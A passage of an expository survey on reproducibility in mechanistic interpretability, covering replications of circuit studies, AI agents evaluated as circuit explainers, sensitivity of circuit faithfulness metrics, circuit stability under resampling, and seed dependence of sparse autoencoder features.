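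The evaluator was right in some of its disagreements with the experts. One expert criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code switched models only after the original one failed to load. The experts also found 20 problems that the evaluator missed. For example, one project reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but that figure came from translation alone.

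The ten human repositories did slightly better, passing 78.9% of checks, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended work. Six of the ten passed the check for error bars or tests, but none of the 20 AI projects did. All the generalisability failures were in the human group, partly because researchers often write code for one model architecture.

More than 90% of the 30 projects, or at least 28, had a reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human repositories did. The failure could be a missing script or only a repeated block. The study is therefore good evidence that released code often needs repair, but weak evidence about how often published numbers are wrong.

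### Replications by people and by agents

A replication of a single paper can examine its claims more closely than a study of many papers can. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues concluded that a few attention heads determine the outcome, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copying.

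The released code was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes to run. Dotsinski and colleagues also fixed coding errors that had produced mismatched results. The original paper states that the prompts include only facts that the model completes correctly without the contradiction. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 for GPT-2 small.

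The main claims held after Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with the stated filter. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. The original study had reported a rise from 4% to 50%, so a large error in the data barely changed this result. The claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone") did not hold for Pythia. According to Dotsinski and colleagues, the original results didn't support it either.

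The replication also showed that the finding was narrow. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and most of these were about which company makes a product whose name includes the company's, such as "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the model still copied the false answer more than half the time after the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, rephrasing the second sentence of the prompt as a question raised that share to about 50% without any change to the model's attention.

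Only some of these problems came from software. Rerunning the code could expose the broken scripts, but finding the unfiltered prompts required comparing the data with the paper's description. The original code measured the average effect correctly, so showing that the effect depends on the topic required new analyses.

Agents can replicate findings much faster than people, but their success is harder to interpret. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. The agent ran its own experiments to work out what each component does, and GPT-5 judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The matches were good but usually imperfect, and they varied substantially between runs. The same model did about as well when given a fixed set of results to interpret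 in one step.

A match may not mean that the experiments supported the published explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the best-known of these circuits, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, without running anything. They then mixed the experimental results with shuffled values, and performance fell sharply only when the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture. So the agent did use the evidence, but it could still largely reproduce the published answer from badly damaged data. Bai and colleagues suggest that memory may also explain the "strongly supports" verdict on the −4.2% circuit.

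A mismatch may not be the agent's fault either. Earlier work had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Whether that is a failed replication depends on how often a head must attend most to the previous token to be described that way.

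They also tested the published labels without relying on human judgement. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, since heads that do the same job should be interchangeable. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much closer heads are to their own group than to other groups. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore reflect real differences between heads, but the boundaries between some of them are vague.

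One way to avoid memorised answers is to use models whose correct explanation is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents on circuits whose correct explanation comes from a program in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations. Memorisation remains a concern for circuits in ordinary trained models.

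### When the code is right and the result still moves

When a replication fails, the first step is to rerun the code in its original environment. If the rerun doesn't give the published number, the likely cause is software or an unrecorded condition. If it does, the next step is to change one thing the paper treats as unimportant, such as the sample of prompts. If a correct program then gives a substantially different answer, the cause is the method.

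Researchers have measured reproducibility most thoroughly for circuits. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over other prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names.

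Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did replacing activations at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

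Even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's difference is close to zero on some prompt, that prompt's percentage becomes enormous. Miller and colleagues saw values in the tens of thousands. Someone who gets 60% instead of 87% should therefore compare the two procedures before looking for a bug.

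Miller and colleagues argue that which connections belong to a circuit depends partly on how they are removed to test them. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so by that test it doesn't belong. An earlier comparison of circuit-finding methods had used the circuit defined by zeroing as the correct answer, while the methods themselves replaced values with those from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

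Later work measured how much circuits change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection in a model. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and looked for a circuit in each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

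$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of connections. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections with that overlap share about 72 of them. Newly generated prompts gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799, although the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the tasks.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues looked for the circuit in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that completes a date range with a later year. One setting gave 28 connections and another gave 10, with an overlap of 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so the two are about equally good by this measure. The overlap was even lower on the task with the two names, at 0.071, or one shared connection. That result is weaker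 evidence, because every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. None had captured the behaviour, so there was little reason to expect them to overlap.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient approximation, its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The approximation often more than doubles the relative variation. Connections are then selected by a cutoff, so a small error can move one in or out of the circuit, as with SAE features near a threshold. Méloux and colleagues concede that circuits may have a stable core that their measure obscures, because it gives marginal and essential connections the same weight.

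They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. More prompts would help if the instability is sampling noise, but not if several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well. The experiments can't fully distinguish between these explanations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead looks for circuits that provably stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

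### Sparse autoencoders and model seeds

Only 23% of the features in Yeung's small SAEs reappeared when the SAEs were retrained with a new seed, and much larger SAEs have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were the same across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features depended more on the seed than those that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

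An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reports the more reassuring result that its training runs were robust to two different seeds. The findings are compatible if "robust" means that the runs had similar overall scores, since runs with similar scores can still learn different features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated each SAE feature's stability, meaning the probability that a similar feature appears in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

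The unstable features were still not noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a synthetic model recovered the right subspace but divided it differently with each seed. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in one SAE is close to a feature in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. A claim about the subspace is therefore more likely to hold with a new seed than a claim about an individual feature, which applies to one trained SAE.

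The language model's own seed raises the same problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. In every size, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied much more than this timing, especially between model sizes. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, a replication on a new model has to identify a head by what it does. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function.
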